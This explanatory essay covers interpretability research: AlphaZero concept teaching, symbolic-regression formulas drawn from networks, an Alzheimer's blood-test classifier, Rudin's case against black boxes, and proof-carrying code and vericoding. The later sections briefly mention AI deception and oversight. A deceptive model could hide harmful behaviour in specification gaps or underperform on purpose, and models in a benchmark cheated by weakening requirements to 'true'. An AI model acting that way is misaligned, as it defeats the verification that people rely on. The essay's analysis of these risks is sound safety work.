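| 2 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6/16 | 7/15 | 6 points |

The last row probably contains a misprint, because the gain of 6 points and the preprint's figure of 44% both fit 7 out of 16. All four players improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers to 24. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. After the lesson, the players still missed about half the puzzles.

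### A bishop that reaches e3 by way of g5

In one Phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster moves White's undeveloped bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has then spent an extra move, and the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

The pawn matters a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing White's queen to a bishop. White takes the knight instead of saving the queen, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White still stands better with the pawn on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but the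 same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

Another puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn directly in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this one too, and later described the key pawn advance as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3.

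Schut and colleagues suggest that the plans in both positions improve White's pieces and use tactics for long-term ends, but they concede that the exact connection isn't clear. They also compared the vector with vectors for known concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing material. A player could not find the move from such a loose description. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was from examples.

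According to the Lichess post, concepts were probably not the problem. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea, and strong players often see an idea but reject it because they overlook a move deep in the variations. On this view, the grandmasters missed Bg5 because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. That could plausibly explain the low scores in Phase 1, but not the improvement, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour.

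### What eleven extra puzzles can show

Luck could explain most of the individual gains. A player who solves 40% of such puzzles on average will often solve two or three more or fewer on one set of 12 than on the next. The player who started at zero could not have done worse, and contributed five of the eleven extra solutions.

The combined result is stronger, but weaker than the paper reports. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so an average of 0.85 implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero, rather than seven. Chance alone is still not a very likely explanation, but there were few players, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

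A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group that took the second test without the lesson. By Phase 3, the players had practised the format and had seen AlphaZero's answers to a dozen or more puzzles, many of them strange-looking moves. A player who learned only to distrust the natural move and look harder at odd ones would probably score better on new puzzles without grasping any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves. That may be right, but the Phase 1 scores suggest that they had not looked hard enough. Marking the reasoning as well as the move gives some protection against lucky guesses, although someone then has to judge the reasoning.

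The student networks were compared with a control, but the grandmasters were not. A similar control for people would give some players equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles chosen without regard to the concept, then test everyone on the same new positions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a more careful design for much easier chess lessons, on forks and pins, which compares useful explanations with placebo explanations and with none. Controls are harder to arrange with world champions, who are few and busy, and Schut and colleagues chose to use the players' time to cover more concepts. Because each player received a different set, nearly all the evidence on whether any one concept can be taught comes from one person and eight puzzles.

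*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct way to test whether a person has learned a concept, which is to show them new positions, ask whether the machine's concept is present, and compare their answers with the machine's. A player who had only become more adventurous would improve little on this test.

A control group would also help show how much the internals contributed. The concept vectors were used to select and group the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only moves. People were already learning from the moves of game-playing systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, which opened up new strategies to human players. The experiment doesn't show whether grandmasters learn more from puzzles grouped by vector than from a few hours studying AlphaZero's best games.

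### Why chess helped, and what came next

Chess made several steps of the method much easier. Its rules are exact, so a program can play out alternative futures from any position, and AlphaZero's search ranks them. This gave the researchers better and worse lines without human labelling. Recorded games from centuries of play give a fair estimate of what people already know. Marking was easy too, because AlphaZero's choice served as the answer key. The scores therefore measure agreement with AlphaZero, and its move was open to dispute in some of the preprint's puzzles. Chess players also already learn from puzzles, so the researchers could teach ideas that they could not put into words.

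A biologist with a model that predicts disease has few of the advantages that chess offers. The model may not provide ranked alternatives to compare, finding out which answers are correct may take years of trials, and experts may not be used to learning from unexplained examples.

Schut and colleagues thought their approach might work on other systems but did not try it, and AlphaZero's code and games remain proprietary. The closest follow-ups also study chess. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) adapts the comparison of better and worse lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, using sparse autoencoders. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses concept vectors from a chess model to guide a language model's written commentary, but the concepts are familiar ones from Stockfish. *Exploring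 Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that concept vectors in a different chess network became less accurate on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, so such vectors may depend partly on familiar arrangements and not just on the concept itself.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in another, and then use these to explain moves in plain language. They test an explanation by whether its ideas carry over to new positions, and report that the method nearly triples the average score compared with simply asking the model. It also finds useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning. But it appears to work from the lines of play alone, without reading the activations of the program that chose the moves.

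## Equations and simple classifiers drawn from scientific models

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, but nobody turned its concepts into something that could play chess without the network. In some sciences, researchers who interpret a network can arrive at a transparent replacement, a formula or small classifier that does the network's job by itself. The function max(a, b) was such a replacement for the small network. But researchers might have found the same simple model by fitting it directly to the data, without training a network.

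### Forces in a network's messages

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained graph networks on simulations of particles that attract, repel or pull on one another like springs. One part of a graph network takes the properties of two particles and computes a message, a list of numbers. The network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and a second part uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration.

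Newtonian mechanics has the same layout, because the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration. But training rewards the network only for correct accelerations, so a message of 100 numbers can carry the necessary information in many ways that look nothing like a force.

Cranmer and colleagues therefore restricted the messages. In one version, a bottleneck, they allowed only two numbers per message in two dimensions and three in three dimensions. To see why this helps, leave mass aside and suppose the second part of the network is a function f that is right for any number of neighbours. If a single neighbour sends message u and exerts force F, then f(u) = F. If another sends v and exerts G, then f(v) = G. When both are present, the network has to return the total force, so

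f(u + v) = F + G = f(u) + f(v)

This makes f linear. If a message also has as many components as a force, f can be inverted, and the messages must be the true forces up to a rotation or stretch.

The next step is *symbolic regression*, a search for short formulas that fit a set of numbers. The program starts with many candidate formulas, changes and recombines them at random, and favours those that are accurate and simple. It returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and the researchers choose the one with the largest proportional reduction in error per added symbol.

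For example, they applied this to a two-dimensional simulation in which the force is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between two particles. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations, and m₂ is the neighbour's mass. The formula (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² had an error of 2.48. Adding two symbols gave (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r², with an error of 0.47. Adding another two lowered the error only to 0.42. The rule picks the second formula, which is the correct law with the two axes mixed.

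Cranmer and colleagues tried to recover the force law in eight test systems, covering four kinds of force in two and three dimensions. They succeeded in all eight with the bottleneck, in six with a penalty on large messages (which pushes unneeded numbers towards zero), and in none with unrestricted messages. Yet the unrestricted networks often predicted about as well. On two-dimensional springs, their test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the bottleneck and 0.045 for the penalty. Predictive accuracy therefore did not show whether the law could be recovered from a network.

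Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, again recovered force laws, using a method that does not require the number of dimensions in advance. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, in which transformers predicted planetary motion accurately without learning Newton's law of gravitation. Symbolic regression on those models' predictions gave different force laws for different samples. Tan and colleagues think an unconstrained network may spread one relationship over several components, so a formula for any single component would describe only part of it. Researchers have also used symbolic regression on recurrent networks, as a step towards turning them into program code.

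### A formula for dark matter

After the particle simulations, where they already knew the answers, Cranmer and colleagues tried a problem without a known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The researchers wanted to use the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos to predict how dense the matter around a halo is, relative to the average. Their data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos.

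They trained a graph network with the penalty on messages. Of the 100 numbers in each message, only one varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network then gave this estimate of the excess density at halo i:

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

M is a halo's mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are constants. Heavier and closer neighbours contribute more. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand from earlier ideas in cosmology.

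The new formula may be similar to the hand-designed one. Its fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then falls very steeply. The hand-designed formula also adds up the masses within a fixed distance, which Cranmer and colleagues set at 20 units. The new formula has seven adjustable constants instead of three, and its distance is fitted rather than set in advance, so some of the improvement could come from this extra freedom.

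The best evidence for the new formula comes from halos left out of the network's training. The researchers removed the 20% of halos with the greatest excess density, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. The formula was clearly more accurate on the denser halos, where its average error was 0.0892 and the network's was 0.142. On the training halos, the network's error was lower, at 0.0634 against the formula's 0.0811, but that comparison probably favors the network, which has far more freedom to fit the data used in training.

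This also means the formula isn't a faithful account of the network, because it doesn't share the network's large errors on dense halos. The researchers took only the formula's form from the network and fitted its constants to the original data. An auditor who used the formula to predict the network's output for a dense halo would often be wrong, but a cosmologist who wants the right density should prefer the formula.

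Tan and colleagues found something similar for the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. They trained a network on a single trajectory and replaced its central part with formulas. The network did better on that trajectory, but the formulas had a much lower average error on 200 others. In both studies, the formulas probably generalised well because the underlying system had a simple structure.

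### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Cranmer and colleagues designed their networks to be readable. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to read Pleiades, a much larger model that its developer, the company Prima Mente, had not designed in this way. Prima Mente trained the seven-billion-parameter model on human DNA sequences, including their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

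Goodfire sells interpretability tools and presents Prima Mente as a customer on its website. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this work "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The claim needs independent support, and no outside group seems to have published a replication.

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente's researchers used Pleiades to turn each fragment into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier to combine these lists and predict whether a person has Alzheimer's. They used blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

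Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less so. Like the small network's probe for whether a exceeds 50, they did not show which information the classifier used. Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

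Goodfire then built a simple classifier without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions of the genome, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of unusually short fragments. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, selected useful measurements in each, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of them. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up these 11 weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability.

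This classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate group, the OPTIMA cohort. This means that if we pick one person with Alzheimer's and one without it at random, the classifier gives the person with Alzheimer's a higher score 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same selection method was also used to build classifiers from other measurements.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the OPTIMA cohort | 95% confidence interval |
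|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals are very wide. Fragment length probably carries some signal in this cohort, but its interval overlaps a lot with methylation's. The apparent gain from combining all three is even less certain. Methylation may also do better with a different model. Qu, Li and Zhao (2026) report in *MethConvTransformer* that a neural network trained on methylation data from several tissues generalised well to an independent Alzheimer's cohort.

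The most important comparison for a replacement is with the original model, Pleiades. Goodfire's account describes Pleiades' performance as comparable to leading protein tests, but gives no AUROC for it on the same 25 people. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the model's 2025 preprint, claims high accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's, but that does not provide the missing comparison. The simple classifier may be better or worse than Pleiades on new patients.

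Goodfire also warns that fragment length could predict the diagnosis because of how the data was collected, not because of the disease. If a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, and storage changed the fragments, both Pleiades' classifier and the simple one could learn this difference from the same 81 people, so their agreement wouldn't rule this out. Success on another cohort makes this explanation less likely, and Goodfire says that validation on larger cohorts is under way. The classifier was no better than guessing at detecting Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it isn't detecting a general sign of brain disease.

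### Rudin's challenge to black boxes

Goodfire's final classifier is a standard statistical model with 11 inputs. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should try to build models like this from the start. She defines a "black box" as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. She says a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the original.

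Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates whether someone will be arrested again and draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with these rules:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
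4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule, and it can prove that no other rule list scores better on the training data. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, reports an average test accuracy of 66.5% for such lists and 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between test sets.

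Both methods are wrong about a third of the time, and both wrongly predict arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. A short list doesn't fix either problem, but a defendant can see which facts produced the prediction and dispute them. The list also gives fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If a form has 130 factors and people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

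COMPAS is weaker evidence against neural networks, because experts designed the score and, as Rudin notes, people could probably understand it if the company published it. The rule list shows that courts did not need a secret score, but not that a simple model can match a large network. For that claim, Rudin relies on other cases. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and the researchers gained more from using models they could understand, which helped them find mistakes in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest for black-box models with explanations, a readable model did just as well.

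Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. When data is limited, many different models often perform about equally well. She calls these the *Rashomon set*, and thinks a large and varied set probably contains at least one model people can understand. This is plausible for tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior offences, where she thinks complex models seldom do much better. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, where the raw input is a grid of pixels. For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, and says early versions are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

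Rudin considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which whoever deploys the black box has to prove that no such model exists. This would be very hard to prove, because CORELS can rule out a better rule list but can't rule out better readable models of every other kind. Rudin's weaker alternative would make organisations report how well readable methods perform on the same task, which seems much more practical.

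### Testing whether the network was needed

Rudin argues that a transparent model might find the patterns that some people think only black boxes can find. The particle simulations show how a transparent model can miss a pattern, even a simple one. Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on data from a system of six particles. The formula it found for the second particle's acceleration fitted badly and did not even include that particle's own position.

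The direct search failed partly because there were too many combinations to consider. Suppose there are a billion possible formulas for the force between two particles and another billion for turning the total force into an acceleration. The raw data contain only total accelerations, so a direct search has to look for both formulas together, among a billion billion combinations. The trained network provides estimates of the separate forces, so the program can search for each formula separately, with two billion candidates in all.

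But the network's designers had built into its structure the assumption that each particle's acceleration depends on a sum over pairs, and the direct search lacked this assumption. A fairer comparison would ask the direct search for one pairwise formula whose sum fits the data. If that worked, most of the credit would belong to the people who chose the structure. However, the unrestricted networks had the same structure and predicted well, yet their messages did not yield the laws. So the structure alone was not enough for this method, and the contents of the messages mattered.

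Cranmer and colleagues do not report running symbolic regression directly on the dark matter simulation data, without the network. Since the formula they extracted from the network resembles the one they designed by hand, a good test would start from the hand-designed formula and let symbolic regression improve it using only the simulation data. If this produced the same formula as the network did, the network would have been unnecessary.

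The Alzheimer's case is harder to judge, because Goodfire fitted the final classifier directly to measurements of the blood samples. Anyone who thought of fragment length could have done the same. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* describes length as one of the most thoroughly studied properties of these fragments, mainly because of its use in detecting cancer. Cui, Du and colleagues had already measured it in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020).

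Goodfire claims that interpretability helped it decide which hypothesis to test first. This is believable, since its researchers had expected methylation to dominate until they studied Pleiades. But their change of mind doesn't show that another team would have missed fragment length. To measure the benefit, one group of researchers could list the signals they would test after studying the model, while another group made a list from the literature alone. Both groups would then test their lists on new patients.

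Goodfire could also repeat the analysis on a copy of Pleiades with random weights, after training a new disease classifier on top of it. A fragment's length is roughly the number of letters the model receives, so a classifier might easily recover it even from an untrained model. If fragment length still dominated the diagnosis, the discovery would depend little on what Pleiades learned from its 1.9 trillion tokens of training data.

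## Turning a neural network into verified program code

Cranmer and colleagues could confirm their force laws because they had programmed the forces themselves. When nobody knows the right answer in advance, a formula or program extracted from a network needs some other guarantee. For programs, one option is a machine-checked proof that the code meets a written specification. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want people to deploy powerful AI only as code with such a proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose using neural networks to discover how to perform tasks, then running conventional code that performs the same tasks and comes with a proof that it is safe.

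### Networks for learning, code for running

The proposal depends on neural networks having an advantage over conventional programs only during training. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a computer can calculate which small adjustments will reduce the error. Altering one character of a Python program often breaks it, so finding a good program requires searching a huge number of separate candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro think conventional software could do a trained network's job about as efficiently, so they expect no loss of performance from replacing the network.

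*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998, is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Finding such a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Checking one is much easier, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the program or the proof. They also wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the program and proof, because even a very intelligent AI can't prove something false.

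Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips that run code only if it comes with an acceptable proof. They would start with systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI. But the plan moves some of the danger from deployment to training, because training a network means running it on powerful chips before anyone has proved anything about it. Somebody would have to isolate the network well enough to prevent harm until its replacement was ready.

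Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. One is for a language model to write it directly, and eventually the proof as well. The model doesn't need access to its own internals to do this, just as a physicist can write down how objects fall without seeing inside her own brain. But they worry that a model may need human-level intelligence before it can put all its knowledge into code, which might be too late. The other way is *artificial neuroscience*, in which a second AI gets full access to the trained network, works out its algorithm and rewrites it as code. This automates mechanistic interpretability and doesn't require the trained network to produce an explanation.

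### From a recurrent network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) tried artificial neuroscience on very small networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a network on examples of a task and then automatically converts it into a Python program.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and carry some numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next:

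hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output. The functions f and g are small neural networks.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains five copies of a tiny network from different random starting points and moves to larger ones until a copy gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then searches back down for the smallest size that works.

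Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, if we double every number in the hidden state and halve the weights applied to it, the outputs don't change. Training picks one of these equivalent sets more or less at random, and the result is usually hard to read. MIPS therefore rewrites the weights in a standard form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without this step used unexplained constants such as 198 and 483, while the program extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them.

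The third step is to turn the hidden states into bits or integers. A network trained to add binary numbers produced 10,000 hidden states that fell into four tight clusters, so two bits are enough to label them. In other networks, the hidden states are spaced at regular intervals. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so MIPS can replace them with those four integers.

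Clusters have no labels, so MIPS tries every way of matching them to bit patterns and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways to match four clusters, 40,320 for eight, and about 21 trillion for sixteen. This search would need to change before MIPS could handle even moderately complicated networks.

With discrete states, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables exactly and inserts them into a Python loop. Here is a tidied version, with clearer variable names, of the program it produced from the network that adds binary numbers:

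```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    output = []
    for i in range(10):
        p = first[i]
        q = second[i]
        output.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = carry + p + q > 1
    return output
```

The two inputs are ten-digit binary numbers, written with the lowest digit first. The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so each output digit is 1 when exactly one or all three of carry, p and q are 1. The last line of the loop works out the carry for the next position. To add 3 and 1, we enter 1100000000 and 1000000000.

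| Step | Carry in | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs are 0, 0, 1 and then zeros, which is 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. Children learn the same carrying method in school with decimal digits. Nobody programmed carrying into the network, and MIPS recovered the method without using any human-written code.

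### What 32 out of 62 means

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. A task counted as solved only if the resulting Python program was 100% accurate.

| | MIPS solved | MIPS failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo solved | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo failed | 13 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo 30, but under very different conditions. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task and saw only short example lists, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can't show that MIPS outperforms any language model, since these models can write far more complicated programs. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model missed, and in early 2024 it could. Later models may well be able to solve those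 tasks.

The researchers also discarded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the score of 32 out of 62 measures how often MIPS can extract a program from a perfect network. If they discarded any tasks, the success rate starting from a new task must be lower. The extracted programs were also simple. More than half only have to store, add or subtract numbers, and none came from a network with more than seven numbers in its hidden state. MIPS failed on the running maximum (the largest number so far), even though this is almost the same job as max(a, b) and a network with a single number in its hidden state had learned it.

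Michaud and colleagues identify two main ways MIPS fails. Sometimes the hidden states are almost discrete, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers in the lookup table, as happened in a task about the difference between two absolute values. A person reading the table could guess the rule and ignore the errors, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry. In other cases, the network calculates with continuous quantities, so there are no discrete states to find. The networks that output the most common number so far seem to work this way.

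The noise looks fixable, and the researchers suggest training on a smaller range of numbers. Continuous computation is a more serious obstacle to using MIPS on language models, whose activations are continuous and often mix several features because of superposition. In the December 2024 journal version, Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as a proof of concept for small-scale tasks.

### Proving that the adder adds

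The researchers also proved the binary adder correct. They translated the Python program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and stated what the program should do. They added hints by hand because the verifier needs help with loops.

The main hint is a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here it describes the carry. A position produces a carry if at least one of its two digits is 1, except when the digits differ and the output digit is 1. In that case nothing was carried in, so nothing is carried out. If the carry is right at one position, the formulas make the output and the next carry right too. Dafny can therefore prove that every digit is right and that the result matches its own built-in addition.

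In a 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that a proof like this covers "any numbers whatsoever", but the published proof covers only pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. There are 1,048,576 such pairs, so a computer could also have checked them all. The example shows that the last step can work, but a proof adds much more when there are too many inputs to try.

The proof also compares the program with ten-bit addition, which drops any carry out of the highest bit, so 1023 + 1 = 0. The program gives the same answer, so the proof is valid, but a user who expected 1024 would be surprised. The proof covers only the Python program, and the network could still go wrong on an input that nobody tried. That doesn't matter if the program replaces the network, but anyone who keeps running the network needs a proof about the network itself.

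### A route that needs no interpretability

By November 2025, Tegmark was emphasising code that models write directly. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), he described "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification, an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker checks the proof. He contrasted this with "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in plain English and get code that may contain bugs. Tegmark said that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

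Vericoding requires no interpretability. Nobody looks at the model's weights, and the program doesn't have to resemble anything inside the model. The checker tests the program the same way whether the model that wrote it is honest or deceptive. Vericoding therefore avoids most of the difficulties with MIPS.

It also means people learn nothing about the model. A deceptive model could hide harmful behaviour in anything the specification leaves out, just as a proof about whole numbers up to 99 would miss the fault planted in the small network. A model could also write a worse program than it could have written, and a proof that the program meets the specification wouldn't reveal this. So vericoding can produce software that people can trust to meet its specification, but it doesn't guarantee that the software reflects what the model knows.

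### How well models write verified code

Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on most of those that passed their quality checks. They gave each model a specification with gaps where the code and proof should go. If the checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts.

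The percentages count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Single models did considerably worse.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Combining the models in this way is legitimate, since the checker identifies the correct answers and a user could ask all nine models. But asking all nine takes nine times as much effort as asking one, and the combined figure doesn't show how well any one model performs.

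The gap between the languages comes partly from how they work. Dafny and Verus pass many small proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to choose the steps itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models have seen more Lean proofs about mathematics than about code. Verus proofs must also account for integer overflow and other limits of machine arithmetic. The tasks were not exactly the same across the languages either. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks in general for this, and their own benchmark, *AlgoVeri*, sets the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in all three languages.

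One of the benchmark's tasks is binary addition, which the MIPS adder also performs. The specification defines the value of a list of binary digits, lowest first, and requires the output's value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. It has no ten-digit limit, so the MIPS program would fail it on 1023 + 1. The task is one of 62 on large-number arithmetic, which were much harder than average. In Dafny, 48% of these were solved by at least one model, compared with only 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

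Tegmark also reported that AI had improved from 68% to 96% on an easier task, where the program already exists and the model only has to complete the proof. The 68% was for one model in 2024, and the 96% combines several models. A fairer comparison is with the best single model in 2025, which reached 89%, still a large improvement in about a year.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean specifications from the benchmark. We can't compare this directly with 27%, because Yao used a smaller set of tasks and allowed up to 50 model calls and searches of Lean's library of proven mathematics. When Yao repeated the original method with newer closed models from US companies, without extended reasoning, performance was roughly steady, so much of the improvement seems to come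 from letting models work for longer with better tools.

*AxDafny* (2026) reports that its system, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the missing proof hints in 725 of 782 existing programs (92.7%). A harder set, based on competitive programming problems, remains difficult. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (October 2026) reports that one configuration with Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a set of Lean software-verification problems for $111. But the benchmark's rules let some proofs rely on axioms (statements accepted without proof) that a stricter standard disallows. Under that standard, the same configuration solved 96 tasks, and a lower-effort one solved 89.

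These scores suggest that writing small verified programs is becoming easy when somebody supplies the specification. In the original benchmark, solutions typically needed fewer than 100 lines, and longer ones failed more often. But in *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use 2,389 more complex problems and also check the quality of specifications that models generate. They conclude that verifiable code is still "a profound challenge" for the best models.

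Making software easier to verify would be valuable even if nobody ever replaced a neural network with code, because verified software protects people against hackers, including AI systems. Yao notes that verified software is already used in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but that each project took a great deal of expert work. Tegmark's group has been trying to verify Signal, the messaging app.

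### Who writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it covers everything they care about. But people may not be able to understand a specification that AI helped write. Suppose an airline asks for software that makes it impossible to fly a plane into a building. One AI turns this request into thousands of lines of logic about maps, speeds and control signals, and another writes the software and a proof. The checker can confirm that the software satisfies the logic, but not that the logic captures what the airline wanted. If no person can follow the logic, the airline is still relying on AI output that it doesn't understand.

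Bursuc and colleagues saw small versions of this problem. They had used language models to translate many specifications from one programming language to another, with a second check by a language model. When they inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had badly translated ones. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but established something other than what the original author intended. They also had to block cheating, such as changing a requirement to "true" so that any program would satisfy it.

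A specification can be much simpler than the program that meets it. For example, it is easier to say that a list must end up in order, with the same items as before, than to write a fast sorting program. Tegmark and Omohundro add that people can start with requirements that are easy to specify, especially in cybersecurity, such as that nobody should be able to access a computer without valid credentials.

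Even a simple specification can leave out something important. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years, the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A system with that code could satisfy a specification that only people with valid credentials can launch. Somebody would have to think to add a rule against codes that are easy to guess, and another covering stolen or leaked codes.

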